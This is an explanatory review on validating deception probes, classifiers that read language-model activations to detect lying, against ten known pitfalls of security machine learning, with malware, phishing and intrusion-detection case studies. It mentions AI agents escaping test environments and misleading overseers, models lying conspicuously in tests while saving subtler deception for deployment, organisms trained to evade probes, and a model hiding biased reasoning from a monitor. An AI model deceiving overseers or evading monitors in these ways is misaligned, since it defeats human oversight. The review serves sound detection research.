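# Validating deception and misalignment probes against the known pitfalls of security machine learning

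## Deception probes and the ten pitfalls of security machine learning

A deception probe is a classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and returns a score for whether the model is lying or deceiving. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it turns input text into output text. Researchers want such a tool because a competent liar and an honest model may produce the same text. The need has become more pressing, and *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites a run of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead the humans in charge of them.

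Computer security researchers have worked on similar detectors for much longer. They have spent decades building classifiers for malware, phishing pages and network intrusions, and detectors with excellent test results have repeatedly proved far weaker in use. The causes recur often enough that researchers have listed them, and the list can serve as a checklist for the evidence on deception probes.

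### How a probe is built and scored

Developers first have to decide what the probe should detect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want to detect strategic deception, which means causing a false belief in someone in order to bring about an outcome. Hollinsworth and colleagues have the less ambitious aim of detecting knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them false, whatever its motive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares eight published probes, notes that "deception" probes are often trained only to detect lies.

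*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step a widely reused recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Researchers take short factual statements and present each one to the model twice, as though the model had written it. The preceding instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one copy and a deceptive person in the other. The text is off-policy, meaning that someone other than the model wrote it.

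As the model processes each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer of the network adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The researchers record that list at a single layer, layer 20 in their work on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and label it honest or deceptive according to the instruction. They discard the last five tokens of each statement, so the text stops at something like "The blue whale is the", before the sentence has become true or false. Otherwise the probe could learn to tell true sentences from false ones instead. The remaining text contains no lie yet, so the label shows only which instruction the model received. The researchers assume that an instruction to deceive puts the model into an internal state resembling that of a model about to deceive.

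The classifier itself is usually a logistic regression. For an activation vector h, the probe has a weight vector w of the same length and a constant b, and it computes a score and a probability:

s(h) = w · h + b

p(deceptive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(h)))

Training means choosing w and b to minimise the average logistic loss over N labelled examples,

J(w, b) = (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ s(hᵢ))),

where yᵢ is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. The loss shrinks as deceptive examples get large positive scores and honest ones large negative scores. In geometric terms w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a given activation lies along it. The language model itself does not change. In the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, h has between 2,048 and 8,192 entries, so a linear probe at one layer has a few thousand parameters and adds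 very little to the cost of running the model.

A probe scores each token of a reply, and these scores are usually averaged. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, average over all tokens of the reply except the model's hidden reasoning. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) instead averages the activations over each reply first, so each reply becomes one row of training data. Once a linear probe is trained, the order does not change its score for a reply, because the mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean activation.

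The last step is to choose a threshold above which the probe raises a flag. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flags 1% of replies in Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers that they use as harmless text. This step is easy to get wrong. When they re-implemented the Goldowsky-Dill probe, they found that the released code used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless replies, whereas the published method used the 99th percentile of whole-reply averages. When they corrected the threshold and changed nothing else, the share of deceptive replies caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

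Cooney and colleagues also train a variant in which they ask the model "did you lie?" and read the activations at the token where it answers yes or no. Hollinsworth and colleagues insert each answer in turn and use the difference between the two scores. Their largest probe is a small transformer with around seven or eight million parameters that draws on six layers and many tokens. Among simple linear probes, though, the wording of the training data seems to matter far more than the probe's design. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes under different settings and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens.

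### Measuring a probe

Suppose a probe scores 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive, and produces these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The true-positive rate is the share of deceptive cases that the probe flags, 80/100 or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags, 18/900 or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are deceptive, 80/98 or about 82%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate (the share of honest cases not flagged), (80% + 98%)/2 or 89%. Plain accuracy would be 96.2%, which is misleadingly high because a probe that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

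Precision and plain accuracy are the only ones of these measures that depend on the base rate, the share of all cases that are deceptive. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy so that they can compare test sets with different base rates. But an operator can't tell from a good balanced accuracy how many alarms will be false.

AUROC, the most commonly quoted figure, uses no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. In 70,560 of them, the deceptive case is flagged and the honest one is not, so the order must be right. In 360, the reverse is true, so the order must be wrong. The counts don't determine the order of the remaining pairs, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.784 to 0.996.

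A probe with an AUROC close to 1 can also miss most cases at the threshold an operator would want. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use software tools, a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the trajectories that contained falsification. At 1%, it detected only 18.9%.

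### What a probe is wanted for

How much these pitfalls matter depends on what the probe is used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a probe is one auditing tool among several, and a moderate signal is enough. Even a probe that responds to misbehaviour in general, rather than to lying specifically, would still help an auditor decide where to look. Under the strong hope, a probe supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5% probability that the model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. Such a claim could support an argument that a system is safe to release.

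The argument for the weak hope is that developers ultimately want to prevent harm, and a model might have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it. A perfect lie detector would then find nothing. The strong hope is supported by the possibility that the most dangerous plans may require a model to know its own goal across many separate conversations. Evidence that a model held such a goal would also distinguish a plan from a one-off mistake, which is often impossible from a single bad action.

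The weak and strong hopes also require different tests. To test the weak hope, a researcher can build a model organism, which is a model trained to show a known bad behaviour, and check that the behaviour occurs. To test the strong hope, the researcher must also show that the organism believes the opposite of what it says. This is already a kind of lie detection, so the test set can only contain lies that researchers can catch by some other method. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and do not claim to have solved it.

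They concluded in June 2026 that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods and that the weak hope is plausible. In October, however, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.90 on five of eight organisms, using much more training data and larger probes. Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues. Hollinsworth and colleagues still name false positives as a likely obstacle to real deployment.

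### The ten pitfalls

The checklist of ten common errors comes from *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022), which groups them by the stage of work where they arise. A condensed version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), keeps the same ten.

Data collection and labelling

- Sampling bias: the collected data do not represent the cases the detector will meet in use.
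- Label inaccuracy: the labels that count as ground truth are wrong, unstable or uncertain.

System design and learning

- Data snooping: the developer uses information that would not be available in use, such as test data or, in temporal leakage, data from later than the test period.
- Artifact features (Arp and colleagues call them spurious correlations): the detector relies on a property that separates the classes in the dataset but has nothing to do with the thing to be detected.
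- Biased parameter selection: settings such as the threshold depend, directly or indirectly, on the test set.

Performance evaluation

- Inappropriate baseline: the comparison leaves out simpler or established methods.
- Inappropriate performance measures: the reported figure ignores the constraints of the job, such as a need for few false alarms.
- Base-rate fallacy: the interpretation ignores how rare the positive class is.

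Deployment and operation

- Lab-only evaluation: nobody tests the detector under realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits.
- Inappropriate threat model: the evaluation leaves out opponents who attack or evade the detector.

Arp and colleagues checked thirty papers from the four leading security conferences against this list and found at least three of the pitfalls in every one. Parts of this criticism are older. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and Sommer and Paxson extended the criticism to machine learning on network traffic in *Outside the Closed World* (2010).

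No published work appears to check deception probes against all ten pitfalls, so a match between a pitfall and a particular probe study is an inference unless the study's own researchers draw it. How much a match counts against a probe depends on which of the two hopes is being tested. Arp and colleagues observe that a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another, depending on the system's purpose. By that reasoning, a probe that actually responds to hostile intent in general could still be acceptable under the weak hope but would fail under the strong hope.

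### How far the comparison with malware goes

Malware detection and deception probing are similar in several ways. Both involve detecting something rare, choosing a threshold, and training on examples that researchers assembled because real ones were hard to collect. Labels in both fields are often second-hand. Malware researchers commonly take theirs from VirusTotal, whose results are not always consistent, while probe researchers take theirs from the instruction in the prompt or from another language model acting as judge. Arp and colleagues illustrate artifact features with an intrusion detector that learns the range of network addresses from which most of the recorded attacks came. A probe that learns to recognise an instruction to pretend would have the same flaw, and Natarajan and colleagues report that probes of this type often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

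Deception probe research differs from security research first in its supply of confirmed examples. Security researchers have enormous quantities of confirmed malware. AndroZoo, one public archive, holds more than 11 million Android apps, benign and malicious, with the number of antivirus detections for each. Nothing comparable exists for strategic deception. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label, and Cooney and colleagues say the same of the case they care about most, a highly capable model with a hidden aim. Datasets of falsehoods can be large. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, which they believe to be the largest such collection. But 76% of the rows are existing datasets with a follow-up question and answer added, and because models rarely deceive spontaneously, much of the rest comes from games, pressure and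 instructions to lie. They call the result largely artificial. Probe researchers who suspect sampling bias therefore mostly can't collect a better sample, as malware researchers can, and have to argue from the lies they have to a kind of lie that nobody has in quantity.

A deception probe also has access to the model's internal activations. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, a question that does not arise when a malware scanner examines a file. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the hidden reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, but the probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. No monitor limited to the visible text could do that. However, a probe's weights are meaningful only for the model that supplied its training activations.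 Cooney and colleagues had to train a new probe for every model they examined, including each organism, so a good result on one model does not validate a probe for that model's successor.

Malware authors adapt to scanners, and Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an adversary who targets the detector specifically. A deception probe may have no adversary if the model it monitors is honest. If there is an adversary, it could be the model itself. Cooney and colleagues raise the possibility that a capable model would recognise a lie-detection test and lie conspicuously in it, saving subtler methods for deployment. To their knowledge, no one has studied this directly. The training process could also act as an adversary without anyone intending it, because rewarding a model for getting past a probe favours activations the probe misses. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) demonstrates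 a deliberate version, with an organism trained to evade the readout. Cooney and colleagues trained none of their own thirteen organisms against a detector, and they list doing so as an important next step.

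## What the pitfalls cost malware, phishing and intrusion detectors

The checklist deserves attention from probe researchers because Arp and colleagues measured the pitfalls in published work. They reviewed thirty papers to find how common the pitfalls are, then re-ran published methods in four areas of security to see how much the results changed when they addressed a pitfall. Other researchers have since audited phishing detectors and security papers that use language models.

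### How common the pitfalls were in leading papers

The thirty papers appeared over ten years. Six are about malware detection, and there are four each on network intrusion, vulnerability discovery and website fingerprinting (inferring from encrypted traffic which site a person visits). The other twelve range from code authorship to online scams.

Six researchers shared the reviewing, with two reading each paper independently and then discussing it with a third, who could settle disputes. Their agreement before these discussions was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Researchers usually treat values above 0.8 as reliable.

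When in doubt, the reviewers sided with the paper. They counted a pitfall only where the paper, its code or its data clearly showed it, and they did not count it where the authors had corrected the bias or narrowed their claims to allow for it. They still found sampling bias at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Only 22% of the pitfalls they found came with any discussion in the paper. In the condensed version of the study, Arp and colleagues also give the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present:

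| Pitfall | Fully present |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | 60% |
| Data snooping | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | 47% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | 33% |
| Artifact features | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | 10% |
| Base-rate fallacy | 10% |

Missing information probably explains some of the lower figures. If a paper made no attempt to explain its model's decisions, the reviewers often could not tell whether the model relied on an artifact. Similarly, they often could not judge parameter selection when a paper did not describe its tuning. Arp and colleagues also chose papers in which machine learning is prominent, and many of these are highly cited, so the figures describe well-regarded work and may not hold for security research in general.

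Data snooping often happens during routine data preparation. A common mistake was to compute word weights or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) on the whole dataset before splitting it, which leaks information about the test data into training. Someone building a probe would make the equivalent mistake by standardising activations with averages computed over both training and test data.

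Arp and colleagues also wrote to 135 researchers behind the thirty papers, and 49 replied, covering 13 of the papers. All 49 accepted that at least one pitfall might affect their own paper. On average they named 2.77, slightly below the minimum of three that the reviewers had found. Asked about the field, 92% agreed that lab-only evaluation is frequent, 77% said the same of the base-rate fallacy and 69% of sampling bias. They were less sure about remedies, and 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid. People who answer a survey like this are probably more sympathetic to it than those who don't, so the replies are weak evidence of opinion across the field. The respondents' admissions about their own papers are more convincing, because they had nothing to gain by making them.

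### Drawing both classes from the same source

For Android malware, Arp and colleagues first examined where the apps in the AndroZoo archive come from. Roughly 80% of all the apps come from Google Play, the official store, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus scanners come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who ignores this difference can easily end up with benign apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese markets.

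To measure the effect, they built two datasets around the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets to one dataset and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They then trained a linear support vector machine on each, using features from two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS. Like a linear probe, this classifier learns one weight per feature. In the results below, recall means the true-positive rate.

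| | DREBIN, different sources | DREBIN, same source | OPSEQS, different sources | OPSEQS, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |

With DREBIN's features, the share of malicious apps that the classifier missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Accuracy barely changed because ten in every eleven apps were benign. The address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as benign, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the Google Play store.

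The drop may have another explanation: malware on Google Play has already got past Google's own checks, so it could be harder to detect. Further experiments by Arp and colleagues are evidence against this. When they trained and tested DREBIN within a single Chinese market, recall was 0.801 for Anzhi and 0.762 for AppChina, both lower than the 0.846 for Google Play. Chinese malware was easy to detect only when the benign apps came from somewhere else. However, a random sample from the whole of AndroZoo gave a recall of 0.852, close to the Google Play figure. The deliberately mismatched dataset therefore shows how large this bias can get, but probably overstates its usual size.

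The same check on a deception probe would use honest and deceptive replies from the same model, in the same format and the same kind of scenario.

### Inspecting what the classifier uses

The play.google.com finding came from looking at which features mattered most, which is easy with a linear classifier but harder with a neural network. VulDeePecker is a recurrent neural network, a type that reads its input in order, and it classifies snippets of source code as vulnerable or safe. Arp and colleagues took 39,757 snippets from its published dataset, all involving buffers, which are fixed blocks of memory. Writing past the end of a buffer is a common source of security holes. The dataset labels 10,444 of the snippets, or 26%, as vulnerable.

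In a random selection of snippets read by hand, some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. A count then showed that 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in safe snippets, as were 96 of the 100 buffers of size 1,024. Only 74% of all snippets are safe, so these sizes are strong clues to the label, even though a buffer's size alone does not make code safe.

Arp and colleagues next trained VulDeePecker and applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards from a network's output to score each input token's contribution. A number placeholder was among the ten most relevant tokens in 70.8% of snippets, and an opening bracket in 61.1%. Brackets occur often in both classes, and the number placeholders frequently correspond to buffer sizes. They concluded that the network relies on combinations of artifacts.

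The evidence that VulDeePecker relied specifically on buffer sizes is less direct than the evidence about play.google.com. VulDeePecker's preparation step replaces numbers with placeholders, so the network's input did not distinguish a buffer of size 32 from one of size 100. Arp and colleagues also acknowledge that the relevance scores are hard for a person to interpret. Feature inspection can raise a strong suspicion, but confirming that suspicion often requires a second test.

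The same preparation step cuts each snippet to 50 tokens, which can remove the information that determines whether the code is vulnerable. The classifier can then be right only by luck or by using something else in the snippet. The probe-training recipe described earlier leaves out similar information by design, since it cuts off each statement before the words that make it true or false.

### Removing the artifact

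Code authorship attribution means identifying programmers from their style. Researchers often test it on files from Google Code Jam, a competition in which everyone solves the same problems, so a classifier cannot succeed just by recognising the problem. Arp and colleagues used 1,632 files from the 2017 competition, written by 204 people who each solved the same eight problems. But most contestants paste a personal template of ready-made code into every file and often leave it unused. A classifier can identify this artifact without learning how the person writes.

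Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes unused code and used it to test two published attribution methods under three conditions. They first trained and tested on the original files. They then kept the trained classifiers and deleted unused code from only the test files, and accuracy fell by 48% for both methods. Finally, they deleted it from the training files as well and retrained, and accuracy was only 6% below the original for one method and 7% for the other.

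The 48% drop shows how heavily the trained classifiers depended on the templates, although some of it may have come from testing them on files unlike any they had seen. The smaller drop after retraining shows how much of the original accuracy could not be recovered without templates. Programming style was a good signal, but the templates were an easier one, and the classifiers used them instead. Similarly, a deception probe that fails when researchers remove an artifact from its test data may still be worth retraining on data without the artifact. Removing the artifact only from the test data would make researchers too pessimistic about the task, and reporting only the retrained result would hide how misleading the original classifier was.

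### Trying a simple baseline

Arp and colleagues tested whether VulDeePecker's complexity improved detection by comparing it with a linear support vector machine that uses only runs of up to three tokens. The linear model had about 66,000 parameters, compared with VulDeePecker's 1.2 million. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, the linear model found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets and VulDeePecker found 81.8%. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.986 and 0.984, so comparing AUROC alone would have hidden this gap. Because the linear model has no access to the overall order of the code, its success suggests that VulDeePecker made little use of that order, although its recurrent network is designed to read code in sequence.

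In network intrusion detection, an even simpler method outperformed Kitsune, an ensemble of autoencoders. Autoencoders are neural networks that learn to reproduce normal input and so reproduce unusual input badly. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet (a small unit of network data), passes them to twelve autoencoders, and feeds their output to a final one that scores how abnormal the packet is. One of its published test sets contains 119 minutes of traffic from a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices. A simulated infection by the Mirai malware begins during the recording.

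Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a rule that uses only the frequency of packets in a ten-second window. They calculated the quartiles of this frequency from a stretch of clean traffic. The rule treats traffic as malicious when its packet frequency is more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the lower quartile or above the upper quartile.

This rule reached an AUROC of 0.998, against 0.968 for Kitsune. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2%. The rule works because, as a plot of the traffic shows, packet frequency changes sharply when the attack begins after 74 minutes, and all benign activity seems to stop at the same moment. A real attack would probably make up a tiny share of the traffic. Arp and colleagues conclude that results on such an easy test set are no reason to prefer a complex detector. They do not suggest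 that the rule would catch Mirai on a real network, or that Kitsune is useless against other attacks.

The researchers chose all four research areas from fields in which they had published, and they picked examples to illustrate the effects the pitfalls can have. The re-analyses therefore show that these effects can be large, but they don't estimate the average effect across security research.

### Phishing data and the shape of a web address

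Phishing researchers often take legitimate addresses from lists of popular websites and phishing addresses from feeds of reported attacks, so the two classes come from different sources. *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) points out that a popularity list contains netflix.com, the site's front page, but not the Netflix login page. An entry in a phishing feed is the full address of a fraudulent page, with a path of folders and file names after the domain. A classifier could separate much of such a dataset by checking whether the address has a path. To avoid this, the study collected the addresses of inner pages from 1,500 domains on the popularity list.

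Front-page addresses are also short. A group at Hacettepe University observed that this makes legitimate addresses in several public datasets much shorter than phishing ones, and therefore easy to tell apart. The effect varies between datasets. *PHISHREV+* (2026), which uses a length rule in its detector, examined 2,319 legitimate and 457 phishing addresses from its training data. No legitimate address was longer than 161 characters, while the longest phishing address had 415. But most addresses were far shorter, and the classes overlapped heavily at the detector's cutoff of 63 characters, which 31.5% of phishing addresses and 20.4% of legitimate ones exceeded.

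Length may also be a real clue to phishing. *SOK: A Comprehensive Reexamination of Phishing Research from the Security Perspective* (Das, Baki and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier analysis of a private dataset in which phishing and legitimate domain names had different length distributions. To find out how much of the length signal is real, researchers need legitimate examples that include inner pages.

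GVIS, a group at the University of León, built the *Phishing Index Login URL Dataset (PILU-60K)* from the addresses of 20,000 legitimate front pages, 20,000 legitimate login pages and 20,000 phishing pages. A detector must be able to tell legitimate login pages from the phishing pages that imitate them. In *Impact of Current Phishing Strategies in Machine Learning Models for Phishing Detection*, Sánchez-Paniagua, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020) found that models trained on datasets from some years earlier did well on those datasets but much worse on the new one. Attackers had changed their methods, so the legitimate login pages may not account for the whole drop. Sánchez-Paniagua, Fidalgo and colleagues (2022) later found that existing techniques had high false-positive rates on legitimate login pages. This result is harder to attribute to changes in attackers' methods, because no attacker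 is involved in those pages.

Another response is to leave out the suspect features. In *Kn0W Thy Doma1N Name* (2018), Shirazi, Bezawada and Ray argued that features taken from the full address are likely to be biased towards particular datasets. They instead trained a classifier on seven features of the domain name. It reached 97% accuracy and detected 99.7% of unseen live phishing addresses. The live test contained only phishing addresses, so it did not measure false alarms on ordinary sites.

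*PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on data quality. Phishing pages often disappear within hours or days, and a program that arrives too late saves an error message or a takedown notice instead of the attack. Dalton and colleagues ran the same cleaning procedure on two earlier datasets, with about an hour of human checking for each. They rejected 65.5% of the phishing pages and 35.6% of the legitimate pages in one dataset, and 43.8% and 14.6% in the other.

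Many of these rejects have titles such as "404 Not Found". In the first dataset, 12,715 of 27,280 phishing pages (47%) have bad titles, compared with 5,018 of 32,972 legitimate ones (15%). In the second, the shares are 24% and 2%. Dalton and colleagues treat these pages as mislabelled data. The imbalance also creates an artifact feature, because a classifier trained on either dataset could raise its score by learning that error pages are phishing. Labelling errors that affect one class more than the other can therefore make a detector look better than it is.

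Duplicates inflate test scores in a different way. While choosing data for a detector, *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) rejected a public phishing dataset in which 47.6% of the rows were duplicates. A random split would put many identical rows in both the training and test sets, and a classifier could get those test rows right by memorizing them.

Dalton and colleagues built their own dataset to avoid these problems. They saved phishing pages within minutes of a report. They took legitimate pages from the anonymised browsing records of more than six million people and from search results for the brands that phishers imitate most often. Their test pages came from a later period than the training pages, and they removed any test page that closely resembled a training page. When they cleaned the finished dataset again, they rejected fewer than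 1% of its phishing pages, but this makes the dataset look better than it is because it had already been through the same cleaning procedure once.

### Whether practice has improved

Better datasets are now available, but recent audits give little sign that typical practice has improved. Das and colleagues surveyed phishing research published mainly between 2010 and 2017 and criticised its balanced datasets, unsuitable metrics and lack of tests on new data. In *SoK: PHILTER*, Alam, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined 55 phishing website detectors, most published since 2019, and found similar weaknesses. Two language models drafted the ratings of the detectors, and two experts checked each rating against the original paper.

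In this audit, 75% of the studies tested their detectors only on popular, well-established legitimate sites. Small business and personal sites often lack the domain age and popularity rank that make a site look trustworthy, and a legitimate shop may display a PayPal button. A detector that has learned to associate new domains, low popularity or brand logos with phishing could therefore pass these tests and still raise many false alarms in use. All six detectors from 2025 classify pages by their features, and five of them were tested only on popular legitimate sites. That is the same proportion as for feature-based detectors of all years, although six papers are too few to establish a trend. About half of the 55 studies also did not account for changes in phishing over time.

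Results from intrusion detection studies are still hard to compare. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes one careful comparison in which random forests (large collections of decision trees) reached 99.9% accuracy and neural networks reached 98%. In two others, different kinds of neural network performed best. Le argues that evaluation design explains the disagreement better than the algorithms do, because the studies differ in design choices that can change accuracy by more than the gaps between the algorithms.

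*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the thirty-paper review for research with language models. Fifteen researchers checked all 72 papers centred on language models that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. They used a new list of nine pitfalls and again assigned two reviewers to each paper. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. The earlier review's figure was 22%, but the lists differ and the later reviewers also counted pitfalls that were only likely to be present, so the two figures cannot show that papers now discuss their pitfalls less often. The audits are also not fully independent, because Arp and two co-authors from the earlier review took part in both.

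Test data leakage was present or likely in 65% of the 72 papers. More than half of those cases were only likely, usually because the test data was public before developers collected the language model's training text. To estimate the effect of leakage, Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test data to the training data of vulnerability detectors. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 0.08 to 0.11. Artifact features were present or likely in 31% of the papers, and only two papers discussed them.

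Two other pitfalls on the new list are relevant to deception probes, although Evertz and colleagues did not study probes. In 47% of the papers, researchers extended findings from the models they had tested to other models without enough evidence. In 74%, they did not identify the exact version of the model. Evertz and colleagues ran one hate-speech detection method on three versions of GPT-4, and the share of hateful posts it caught ranged from 41% to 82%. Probe researchers who use a language model to label replies as deceptive could likewise get different labels from a different version of that model.

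Language models used to detect vulnerabilities also rely on shortcuts like those in the VulDeePecker data. Evertz and colleagues cite work in which language models scored highly on vulnerability benchmarks even after researchers had removed the structure of the code, but could not tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. Comparing a function with its patched version is a stricter form of same-source sampling, because the two differ in little apart from the flaw the detector is supposed to find.

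## Label audits: are the test examples lies?

Every score for a probe comes from comparing its output with labels. If a label is wrong, the probe can lose credit for a right answer or gain credit for a wrong one, and a better threshold or metric will not fix that.

Malware researchers have the same problem with antivirus verdicts, which are inconsistent and can change over time. Arp and colleagues recommend waiting until the verdicts settle before labelling, and checking a random sample or the false positives by hand.

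Researchers can repair random labelling errors fairly well. Arp and colleagues flipped 9.7% of the labels in an Android malware training set at random, which badly damaged the detector they trained on it. A published cleaning method then found 84% of the flipped labels, wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the correct ones, and restored most of the lost performance. Errors in deception data are less likely to be random. If researchers count every role-play as a lie, the errors are consistent, and a method that looks for inconsistent labels would probably miss them. Disputed labels are also checked differently, since a malware analyst can take the file apart to see what it does, while a deception researcher would have to establish what the model believed.

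### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues describe three ways that apparent strategic deception can be something else. One is that the behaviour may be a reflex. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes, and only this is strategic. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably closer to the opossum than to the poker player.

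Researchers have to change the circumstances to tell a habit from a strategy. For example, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit. With a model, researchers can change what the prompt implies about the listener.

Without such tests the right label can be unclear. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit,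 but say that finding out would take further investigation. If it is only a habit and the test set labels it as strategic deception, a perfect detector would be marked wrong for not flagging it.

Role-play is the second difficulty, and their main example is MASK, a public benchmark of honesty under pressure. MASK counts an answer as dishonest if it contradicts what the model believes, as shown by its answer to a neutral question or by a fact supplied in the prompt. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a fictional scene, with stage directions about snapping to attention, in which the agent assures the President that all is well. MASK's procedure labels this answer dishonest, but the model, like an actor speaking false lines, may not be trying to deceive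 anyone.

Smith and colleagues tested how realistic these scenarios seem to models by asking several Google models whether they would be likely to meet each MASK system prompt in deployment. They asked the same about prompts from real applications. Every model except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than the real ones. Because that question might itself suggest that a prompt is fake, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of each prompt most likely had. It very often named an AI safety or machine learning researcher for MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

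These tests show that the models can recognise an artificial scenario when asked to consider it, but not that they recognise it while answering. The stage directions are more direct evidence, though they come from a single illustrative reply.

Third, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim without strong contrary evidence or near-jailbreak prompts. After MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it return to its real identity.

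They conclude that Gemini had probably come to believe it was Qwen, and wasn't simply obeying its system prompt. The effect disappeared when the prompt told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen, and also when it had to play much less plausible characters. If Gemini did believe it was Qwen, a researcher who established its identity in a neutral conversation and then labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be mislabelling a sincere answer.

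### Five partial workarounds

Ignoring intent and looking only for knowing falsehoods avoids some of these problems. Knowing falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception, and an auditor could question a suspect model and test its answers for falsehood. But the same three difficulties recur in another form. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a fictional character's lines count as false statements by the model.

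Labels can also come from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, there is little doubt about the label, and Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models. However, this method labels any deception the model does not put into words as honest. A probe that only recognises written talk of deception would score well on such a test set.

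Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains it on invented documents in which some claim is true. Smith and colleagues cite work showing that this sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. Further training can stop the model from readily admitting the belief, but this also removes the easiest evidence that the model holds it. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes the model's answers but that the model will not reveal.

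An AI agent's actions can also be evidence that it is lying, because they can contradict what it says. But realistic settings allow more innocent explanations for the contradiction, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

Finally, a probe trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but they object that nobody can test it without examples confidently labelled as strategic deception. A developer would want such a test before pausing a deployment because of a probe.

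These arguments show how labels can be wrong, but they do not estimate how many are.

### How many labels change under review

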